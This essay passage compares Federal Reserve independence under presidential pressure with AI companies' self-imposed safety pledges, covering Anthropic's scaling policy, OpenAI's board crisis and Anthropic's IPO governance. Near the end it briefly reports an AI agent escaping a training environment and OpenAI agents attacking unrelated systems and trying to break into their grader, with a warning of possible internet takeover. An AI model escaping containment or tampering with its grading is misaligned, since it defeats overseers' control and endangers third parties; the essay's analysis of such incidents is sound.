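Investors mostly reacted mildly. On 26 August 2025, the day after Trump's letter to Cook, two-year Treasury yields fell by a few hundredths of a percentage point and thirty-year yields rose slightly. This was the Turkish pattern on a tiny scale, with investors expecting lower rates soon and a little more inflation later. Share prices edged up. In January 2026, when Powell disclosed the subpoenas, gold climbed about 2 percent to a record, but American shares also closed at a record. Gold then fell about 9 percent on 30 January, the day Trump named Warsh, whom many investors thought tougher on inflation than the other candidates. Speculators rushing to sell after gold's steep rise in the preceding weeks probably account for much of the fall.

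An October 2026 study by Baretti and colleagues is more systematic. They had three AI language models sort 11,696 Reuters articles, keeping a classification only when at least two models agreed. This left 666 occasions on which a serving politician publicly pressed the Fed, 579 of them for easier policy. They then estimated how interest rate futures moved on those days, allowing for inflation, unemployment, recent share and oil prices, and scheduled Fed announcements. The table gives the change in the expected rate, in basis points, for each episode of pressure for easier policy.

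| Expected rate for | All presidents, 1988–2025 | Without Trump's presidencies |
|---|---|---|
| Current month | −0.91 | −1.58 |
| One month ahead | −0.62 | −1.37 |
| Two months ahead | −0.57 | −1.37 |
| Three months ahead | −0.50 | −1.24 |

The largest effect in the full sample is equivalent to a rise of three to four percentage points in the probability of a quarter-point cut. Traders may react less to Trump because he makes such demands so often, or because they think the Fed is less likely to give way to him. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Measures of expected inflation and market volatility did not move detectably, so traders seem to have expected slightly easier policy without losing confidence that the Fed would control inflation.

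Politicians tend to call for rate cuts when the economy is weak, and a weak economy would lower expected rates anyway. Baretti and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that the reaction is about 1.5 basis points larger when presidents from the current president's party have appointed most of the Board's governors. A weak economy is a reason to cut rates whoever appointed the governors. But the Board's majority has changed only a few times since 1988, so the comparison may also reflect other differences between those periods. If the result is right, traders would take Trump's demands more seriously once he had a majority on the Board, which Cook's removal could have given him.

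For Trump's second term, the study cites preliminary research by Frankovic and Karau that finds a less reassuring pattern. After his interventions, traders still expected lower short-term rates, but gold prices and expected volatility rose while the dollar, shares and oil fell. The fall in share prices is worrying because cheaper borrowing alone should raise them. It suggests that investors were also marking down American assets because of the conflict itself.

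In early December 2026, traders put the chance that the Fed would raise rates by another quarter point on 9 December at about 96 percent, according to Mark Hamrick, who writes an economics newsletter. They expected the increase even though employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November and the president wanted lower rates.

It is hard to tell from small market reactions how much markets constrain the president. Investors who expect the courts to keep Cook in office have little reason to sell bonds when Trump tries to dismiss her. He then sees almost no financial penalty for trying, even if a successful dismissal would bring a large one.

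### Which constraints held

Without her legal protection, Cook might have lost her office during her lawsuit, as Slaughter did at the Federal Trade Commission. A lower court had also let Slaughter stay while she sued, but the Supreme Court blocked that order well before it ruled on her case. Cook stayed in office because of the for-cause rule and judges willing to enforce it quickly.

They protected her seat but could not determine how anyone voted. Burns had much the same legal protection as Cook and probably still gave Nixon what he wanted. Warsh's colleagues and his concern for his own reputation explain the rate increase of September 2026 better than the statute does. Defying the president was also fairly easy, because inflation was too high and few economists supported a cut. A recession with inflation near 3 percent would be a harder test, because a chairman could give way and plausibly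 say the economy required it.

Rugaber cites economists who say that Trump's actions have threatened the Fed's independence, and there is a good case that they have already weakened it. Before August 2025, presidents had left governors in office even when they disliked their votes, partly because nobody wanted to find out what would happen if a president broke that convention. Future presidents now know that they can try to remove a governor without causing a market panic. Some good candidates for governor may decline the job because they know that opposing a president may lead officials to search their old financial records and keep them in court for more than a year. By the Supreme Court's reasoning about appearances, this does harm even if Cook wins.

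In her October vote, Lisa Cook favored higher interest rates than the chairman Trump had appointed, although she had more to fear from Trump than any other governor. This is evidence that his pressure has not changed how the Fed sets rates. The Fed's rate decisions are probably about as independent as before, but the convention that protected the people making them has weakened.

Roberts wrote that any change to the Fed's protection "must come from Congress, not the courts". The ruling restrains only the president, and Congress can still delete the words "for cause". Congress could also strengthen the protection by listing the grounds for removal and specifying how a hearing must work, which would settle much of the dispute over the hearing on 14 December. Congress had done neither by early December 2026.

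## Governance pledges at AI firms, 2015–2026

Weakening the Federal Reserve's legal protection takes an Act of Congress. The companies that develop the most advanced AI systems have also made public commitments meant to restrain them, but they wrote most of these themselves and can often change them without outside approval. Some are promises about the company's own conduct, such as to stop training a model it cannot make safe. Others delegate the power to replace the company's leaders to a body that does not answer to management. Governments tried both methods against inflation, first announcing targets for the money supply and then making central banks independent.

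Most of the evidence comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of a model if that model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

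Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them later. It also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The board of directors could change the policy at any time, but it had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. The trust, which had no financial stake in the company, could not veto changes.

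According to Anthropic (2026), the policy did change what the company built. ASL-3 deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. To meet this standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic judges its own policy generously, but it was at least able to meet ASL-3 by itself at a reasonable cost.

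It did not expect this to last. On 24 February 2026 it released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the undertaking to pause.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that the thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. An if-then promise is of limited use when nobody can tell whether its condition has been met, and outsiders cannot easily catch a company that breaks it. Canzoneri's central bank posed a similar problem, because outsiders could not tell a bad forecast from cheating.

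Another of Anthropic's reasons was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, governments would see the dangers and help coordinate safeguards. Some of the safeguards it had in mind may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

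Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits the company to two kinds of publication:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for reducing risk, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress.
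- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain what the models can do, what could go wrong and how far current safeguards fall short of the industry-wide recommendations. In certain circumstances outside experts must review a report with few or no redactions. Anthropic chooses the experts, and its models in February did not yet require a review.

The company therefore dropped a restriction on its actions and took on more duties to explain them. Britain had a similar arrangement between 1992 and 1997, when the chancellor still set interest rates but the public could eventually read the advice he had rejected.

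Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the change in an interview with *Time* magazine, saying it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, since a pause by one careful developer might only leave less careful ones in front. According to the magazine, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's own leaders judge both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

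Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* he worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Critics can also point out that the pledge mattered most in the situation that led Anthropic to drop it, since a promise to pause is easy to keep when nobody needs to pause. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. This comes close to what Kydland and Prescott called time inconsistency. Anthropic did learn some things after 2023, notably how ambiguous the tests would be. But ambiguity about the danger is a reason to redesign the thresholds and does not obviously count against pausing. The company's announcement of version 3.0 does not mention the pause.

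Anthropic has said it will keep revising the policy. Its position on stopping alone had not softened by October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its initial public offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies closely, concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but wants any other measures to slow the most advanced AI to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document as well as a legal one, so it may not be the best guide to what Anthropic's leaders would do in a crisis, although investors will have relied on it when they bought their shares.

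### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI delegated from the beginning. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise capital, capped the returns its investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

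On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, writes that the directors saw this as a threat to OpenAI's fundamental mission. Four of the six directors had voted without the other two, Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. The board gave Microsoft and the staff almost no warning and explained very little afterwards.

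By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and new directors replaced them.

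The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overturned its decision. But like Argentina's Martín Redrado, the directors found that being legally in the right was not enough. OpenAI's value lay largely in its employees, who could all leave in the same week, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with almost no staff.

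The episode is an imperfect test of whether a safety body can overrule management. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and that the old directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The old directors also handled the dismissal badly. A board that had prepared its case and explained it to the staff might have done better, though it would still have faced employees who were about to make a lot of money.

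OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a public purpose stated in its charter. The nonprofit kept a minority stake and the right to appoint the company's directors. One person told Fortune (2026) that they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the company's structure get in the way of selling shares to the public.

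### Tallarita's doubts and Caputo's proposal

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School examined both OpenAI's structure and Anthropic's trust. According to Caputo, Tallarita sees such arrangements as meant to "isolate corporate governance from the pressures of profit maximization" and to limit the chief executive's power, but doubts that they will restrain the profit motive. He thinks an internal safety team will not survive unless the company's basic structure includes a power that can counterbalance the chief executive.

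Caputo thinks the events at OpenAI support his view. After the old board left, almost half of the company's AI safety researchers also left, and the company largely dismantled their teams. These events may even justify a more pessimistic view than Tallarita's, because OpenAI's board did have a power of this kind. Its control of the company was built into the legal structure as firmly as a lawyer could make it.

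In October 2024 Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed keeping a strong board or trust at the top and adding protected safety teams further down, modelled on agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission.

His example is the procedure OpenAI then used for dangerous capabilities. A Preparedness Team tested new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leadership and the board. Leadership chose what to do, and the board could overrule it. The board formally had the last word, but it depended on the two groups for its information. The chief executive appointed the advisory group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, so the group had little time to build experience,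 and the procedure did not protect members of either body from dismissal. If the Preparedness Team saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

Caputo proposes three changes to this system, each with a counterpart at the Fed. Members of both groups would be protected from removal. The board would have to ratify appointments, much as the Senate confirms governors. And the company would set aside money for the groups' work, independent of its continued growth, so that members could oppose the chief executive without endangering their livelihoods.

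He accepts that all this would slow a company down and leave it less to spend on useful products. He also thinks that democratic regulation would be better than any internal arrangement, and that even good institutions might not be enough.

The Supreme Court has since complicated his choice of models by ending the Federal Trade Commission's protection, though its reasoning about presidential power has no bearing on how a private company treats its staff. Enforcement is a more practical difficulty, because American courts seldom order a private employer to keep someone it wants to dismiss. A safety researcher who lost her job in breach of these rules could probably hope for money at best, a remedy Chief Justice Roberts thought too weak to protect Lisa Cook. In practice a safety team would have to rely on the board to defend it, though OpenAI's board was unable to protect its own position.

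A chief executive who chooses who informs the board may never need to confront it. The proposal would still help in that case, because protected teams would make it harder to keep bad news from the directors, even if they gave the directors no more power to act on it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic designed its trust in 2023 as a more durable form of delegation. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their power over the board was to grow over time. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with American regulators on 26 October. It sets out how the trust would operate once the public could buy shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with five classes of stock, and it describes its governance structure in the prospectus as "novel".

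| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Together, 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
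| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it choose four of the seven directors but gives it no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The founders hold the single Class F share, which decides the general vote, including the election of the other three directors and ordinary shareholder resolutions. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found the same division in the final prospectus of November, with an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats.

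According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies Anthropic's trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They give advice and choose directors, who supervise the executives. A central bank's rate-setting committee, by contrast, makes the important decision itself. If Anthropic's management wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected.

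Before the offering, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of some major steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, infers that the notice was meant to give the trust time to block such a step through its directors.

According to the same analysis, the trust had the right to a board majority but had not filled the seat that would have given it one. In early October 2026, one of its four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left the board with three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

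The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, compared with fourteen years for a Fed governor. But neither management nor the founders make the appointments, so a short term gives them less of a hold over trustees than it would if trustees needed their approval. The trust must tell the board's nominating committee before it appoints anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, using an exemption from Nasdaq's usual independence rules. She is a founder and Dario Amodei's sister. Advance notice gives management a chance to object, but not a veto.

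At the time of the filing, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists them as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Their backgrounds support his view, although trustees who mainly choose directors may need judgement about people more than technical knowledge.

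Founders' control is the newer part of the structure. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve it. According to figures Lichtenberg takes from the filing, each of the seven founders owned about 240 million shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake. After that, they will together own about 2 percent of Anthropic but still win every general vote on which most of them agree. If there is no majority among them, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

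Anthropic's prospectus warned public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. They still bought the shares, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold the shares at $83 and that they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50. They closed the next day at $88.91.

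### Overriding the trust

The founders' 50.1 percent would not ordinarily be enough to take away the trust's seats. Under Delaware law, a company's board must propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it, and the holders of a class of stock vote separately on a change that would harm that class's rights. The charter in force just before the offering went further, requiring the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock.

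However, Anthropic had included a way around the trustees from the start. When it described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. An older charter, reproduced in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, has a clause that may be the one allowing this. The clause could be satisfied either by 85 percent of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own share, or by a combination of the founders' voting stock, half of the earliest investors' preferred shares and 75 percent of the other voting preferred shares.

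By October 2026 the charter no longer contained a clause that let other shareholders override the trust. The analysis by loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and called on the company to publish it. A commitment is hard for outsiders to rely on if they cannot read the terms for revoking it. For central bank independence, those terms are public, because anyone can read the laws that Congress or the British Parliament would have to change.

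Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, are presumably part of how they would do this. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved away from outside investors, whom Fortune described in June as holding a "kill switch", and towards people who work at the company.

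This would appeal to a company worried that shareholders might force it to put profit first. Employees chose to work at a firm that advertises its concern about safety, and many might defend the trust against a founder who had lost interest in it. But at OpenAI, employees threatened to leave and so defeated the body set up to restrain management, without any formal vote. At Anthropic, the founders would need employees' support to overrule the trust, and the trustees would be opposing founders and employees who work together every day and whose savings depend on the company's share price.

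The trust is likely to become more important as founders leave. When the Class F share lapses, the directors will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that nobody can replace the whole board in one election. The trust's share has no expiry date. Anthropic has also planned for the share disappearing or passing to someone not committed to the company's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, which require them to weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. In Delaware, though, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to do so.

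## Where the comparison with AI firms holds and where it fails

Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy, and its founders and employees can probably overrule its trust, but that does not make either arrangement empty. A promise that its maker can withdraw still has value if withdrawing it would seriously harm the maker. Parliament could end the Bank of England's control of interest rates with a short Act, yet investors lowered the inflation they priced into British bonds within days of Gordon Brown's 1997 announcement that the Bank would set rates.

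A firm can earn trust by keeping a promise when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its work on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no security incident had forced the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it in research on more capable ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real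 competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment.

A six-week delay is a moderate sacrifice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so six weeks is nearly two fifths of a doubling. In Backus and Driffill's model, a policymaker who plans to give way later also behaves well at first, so early sacrifices prove little about what a company will do when more is at stake. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's own account of when it would otherwise have started.

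Staff and customers can also reward good conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that he has sometimes seen the same happen with customers and the media. He gives no figures and has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible because AI firms compete hard for a small number of researchers.

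### Who has to agree

Keefer and Stasavage found that veto players protect a central bank best when they disagree with each other. The West German states defended the Bundesbank because they wanted to keep their power of appointment, whatever they thought about inflation. At Anthropic, the founders hold just over half of the general vote, and the people whose help they would apparently need against the trust work for the same company. A majority of the seven founders has to agree, which gives some protection against one of them changing his or her mind, but much less against a change that suits the whole company.

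The trustees are better placed to object because they have no money at stake. The policy of February 2026 also gives them a vote in one important case, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research group GovAI. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model partly because other companies' models already create much of the same danger, the trust and the board must both approve the risk report that makes this argument. But Anthropic can revise the policy, including this requirement.

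The comparison could still hold even if AI firms face only weak veto players. A British or New Zealand government with a secure majority also faces few veto players, yet neither country has taken back control of interest rates. If anything deters those governments, it is more likely to be the risk of losing the confidence of voters and investors.

### Who punishes a breach

Lenders do not always punish a government that interferes with its central bank. American bond yields barely moved when Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook. But lenders lose money when a government causes inflation, and in Turkey they demanded higher long-term rates while the central bank was cutting its policy rate.

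An AI company's shareholders may gain when it breaks a safety promise, because the company can sell a better product sooner. Tallarita, writing about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, argues that nobody in an ordinary company can enforce a social purpose and that investors press boards to abandon it. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, and investors who provide it usually ask for influence in return.

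Anthropic's founders have kept shareholders' influence small by retaining voting control, but the company still needs investors' money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make new capital more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares.

There is no visible sign that investors penalized Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. Nine months later, the company raised a record sum from the public. Investors may not have cared about the change, or may have thought it sensible, since the company kept every safeguard already in place. They do care about the product. Mowshowitz links slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', though quarterly revenue still rose 45 percent to $16.8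 billion.

Employees can harm a company more than most shareholders can, but they might not use that power to defend a safety commitment. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it against the board that was supposed to restrain management. Safety researchers who resign in protest hurt the company, but they also leave fewer people inside to object next time.

The two cases also differ in how much power the victims have over whoever harmed them. Inflation hurts voters, who can remove the government that caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are neither shareholders nor customers of the company responsible.

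### What outsiders can see

Central banks announce interest rates as soon as they set them, and in most rich countries a statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month, so people can compare the target, the decision and the result. The separation between the bank and the statisticians matters, as became clear when Argentina's official inflation figures lost credibility after 2007.

AI companies make many of their important decisions in private, and they produce most of the evidence on whether those decisions were safe. No monthly figure shows how close a company came to disaster, so a year without a serious accident may be due to good safeguards or good luck. Williams and Freund add that the old version of Anthropic's policy gave the company a reason not to investigate too closely, because declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards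 or a pause.

Outside review helps, but a firm can limit what reviewers publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose that this evidence had been redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

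An AI company may well have a good reason to withhold the details that would let the public check a safety claim, because those details may also show a rival how to build a stronger model. Central banks do not have this problem. The Bank of England loses no competitive advantage to the Federal Reserve when it publishes its forecasts.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly measuring three things: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If outside evaluators check them, these measurements would show whether a company is changing its behaviour, but not how much danger remains. They are closer to the interest rate a central bank sets than to the inflation it tries to control.

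### Whether there is a next round

In Barro and Gordon's model of reputation, people punish a broken promise the following year. A bad enough AI catastrophe could leave nobody able to do so. Even after the hyperinflation of 1923, Germany was able to introduce a new currency, and people remembered what had happened to the old one.

Companies can learn from small failures before larger ones happen, but nobody can guarantee that the small ones will come first. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

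Even without a catastrophe, a company may treat a round as the last one. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is to build AI that builds better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. If the first company to succeed can expect to stay ahead for good, later distrust will do it little harm. Its promises are then weakest just before the step that most worries people, much as a government's promises are weakest in its last year in office.

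### What rivals do

When a central bank keeps its rates steady while others cut theirs, its currency usually rises. Exporters complain, but cheaper imports help hold down inflation, so the bank can still meet its target.

An AI company that waits while its rivals carry on may lose customers, researchers and influence over how the industry develops. Its restraint also achieves less than a central bank's, because the company cannot protect even its own customers from a rival's model, whereas a careful central bank can keep prices stable at home whatever happens abroad. This difference weakens the comparison most, and it underlies Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

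Companies can also copy each other's good practices. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first. Anthropic has promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. But Williams and Freund worry that companies will now cite Anthropic's change as a reason to weaken their own commitments.

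### Time to earn trust

The Bundesbank had decades to build its reputation. Vansteenberghe detected no change in the stability of inflation in the first five years after central bank reforms. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026.

A commitment can be credible while it is still new, as the reaction of British bonds to the Bank of England's independence in 1997 showed. But the Bank was then three centuries old, and Britain had already spent more than four years publishing an inflation target and reporting on it. Investors also knew what the Bank would be doing in ten years. AI companies have to write safeguards for models whose abilities they can barely predict two years ahead, so even a company acting in good faith will have to revise its promises often. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether a revision is an update or a retreat, and a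 convention has little time to form.

### A prize that outgrows the pledge

In the squared-loss version of the Barro–Gordon model, a more ambitious government is more tempted to break its promise, but the penalty for breaking it rises in proportion. For an AI company, nothing guarantees that the penalty will grow as fast as the temptation.

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready. Breaking the promise would earn it an extra profit of 1 in the first year, and this gain doubles every year as AI becomes more useful. A breach has a fixed revocation cost of 1.5, from things like legal work and bad publicity. The company would also lose one year of trust, which would have been worth 5 the next year through easier hiring, loyal customers and lighter regulation. The company weights next year's losses by 0.8, so the lost trust counts for 4 and the total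 cost of a breach is 5.5.

| Year | Prize for a breach | If nobody foresees the growth | If everybody foresees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Promise kept | Promise kept |
| 2 | 2 | Promise kept | Promise broken |
| 3 | 4 | Promise kept | Promise broken |
| 4 | 8 | Promise broken | Promise broken |

If the growth surprises everyone, the company keeps its word for three years and breaks it in the fourth. This can happen even if its leaders were sincere at the start and their values never changed.

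If people foresee the growth, the promise fails sooner. They know the company will break it in year 4, so they will not trust the company that year whatever it does in year 3. By breaking the promise in year 3, the company therefore loses only the fixed 1.5 and gains the prize of 4. People can work this out too, so the company has no trust to protect in year 2 either. The revocation cost is enough on its own to prevent a breach only in year 1.

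The numbers are invented. The example assumes that the company cares only about money, that everyone notices a breach at once, and that distrust lasts a year. The result depends most on the assumption that trust stays worth 5 while the prize grows. If trust were always worth five times the current prize, the promise could hold indefinitely, as it can for Barro and Gordon's government.

Some of the value of trust surely grows with the company, because a larger company has more customers to lose. But customers who have built their business around a model cannot easily leave, and rapidly rising share prices make hiring easier even for a company with a poor reputation. The evidence is too limited to show how fast the penalty for losing trust grows. The available evidence, including the lack of any visible market reaction to Anthropic's change of policy, gives little reason to expect the penalty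 to keep pace with revenue that rises 45 percent in a quarter.

### Founders who mean it, and facts that change

The example leaves out the possibility that some shareholders keep the pledge out of conviction. Anthropic's founders may care more about safety than its other shareholders do, in which case giving them control resembles appointing Rogoff's conservative central banker. If they would give up 3 a year rather than break their word, and everyone foresees the growth, the breach comes in year 4 instead of year 2.

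If the commercial prize for breaking a pledge keeps doubling, it will eventually exceed any fixed amount that founders would give up to keep the pledge. But founders who fear a catastrophe may become willing to give up more as their models become more dangerous. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means this, no commercial prize would be large enough to make Anthropic continue in that case. But outsiders cannot check in advance whether he means it, and they have no part in choosing or replacing the founders. A conservative central banker, by contrast, serves a limited term and usually pursues a goal that elected politicians chose.

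Companies also need some freedom to change course. Rogoff's ideal central banker still responded to large shocks, and a safety rule from 2023 may be wrong for a model from 2026. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could retain its commitment and pause when necessary, retain it but use an escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third option because they thought it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

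The policy had an escape clause in a footnote. By the second version, the clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to urge the American government to act. Williams and Freund disliked this option because it would have given the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the danger.

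Britain's override clause suggests a fourth option. Anthropic could have kept the commitment but allowed itself to suspend it publicly for a few months at a time, giving reasons each time. The commitment would have come back into force unless the company renewed the suspension, and each renewal would have given critics a specific decision to oppose. If the company expected its rivals to go on without comparable safeguards for years, this would have amounted to repealing the commitment a few months at a time. Even so, unlike deletion, it would have kept open the question of whether to restore the commitment.

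The loss of the pause commitment particularly worried Williams and Freund at first. They say they are less concerned about it than others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If most experts agreed, the promise already had little credibility. But many other people had thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### Enforcement from outside

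California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company cannot repeal this requirement, but it can change its framework. If the change is important, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes a voluntary promise enforceable until the company withdraws it, and it makes the withdrawal public. This is similar to the British override clause, except that an override also needs Parliament's vote and expires.

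The penalties are small. The state's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A court ruling that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. The law may also make companies more cautious about what they promise. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so the document that binds it doesn't have to include its most ambitious goals.

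Mandatory disclosure fills part of the gap in visibility. Under SB 53, developers also have to send the state summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every quarter. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's published risk reports contain roughly the same kind of information. Developers are still reporting on themselves, but under the legal duty a false statement is illegal as well as embarrassing.

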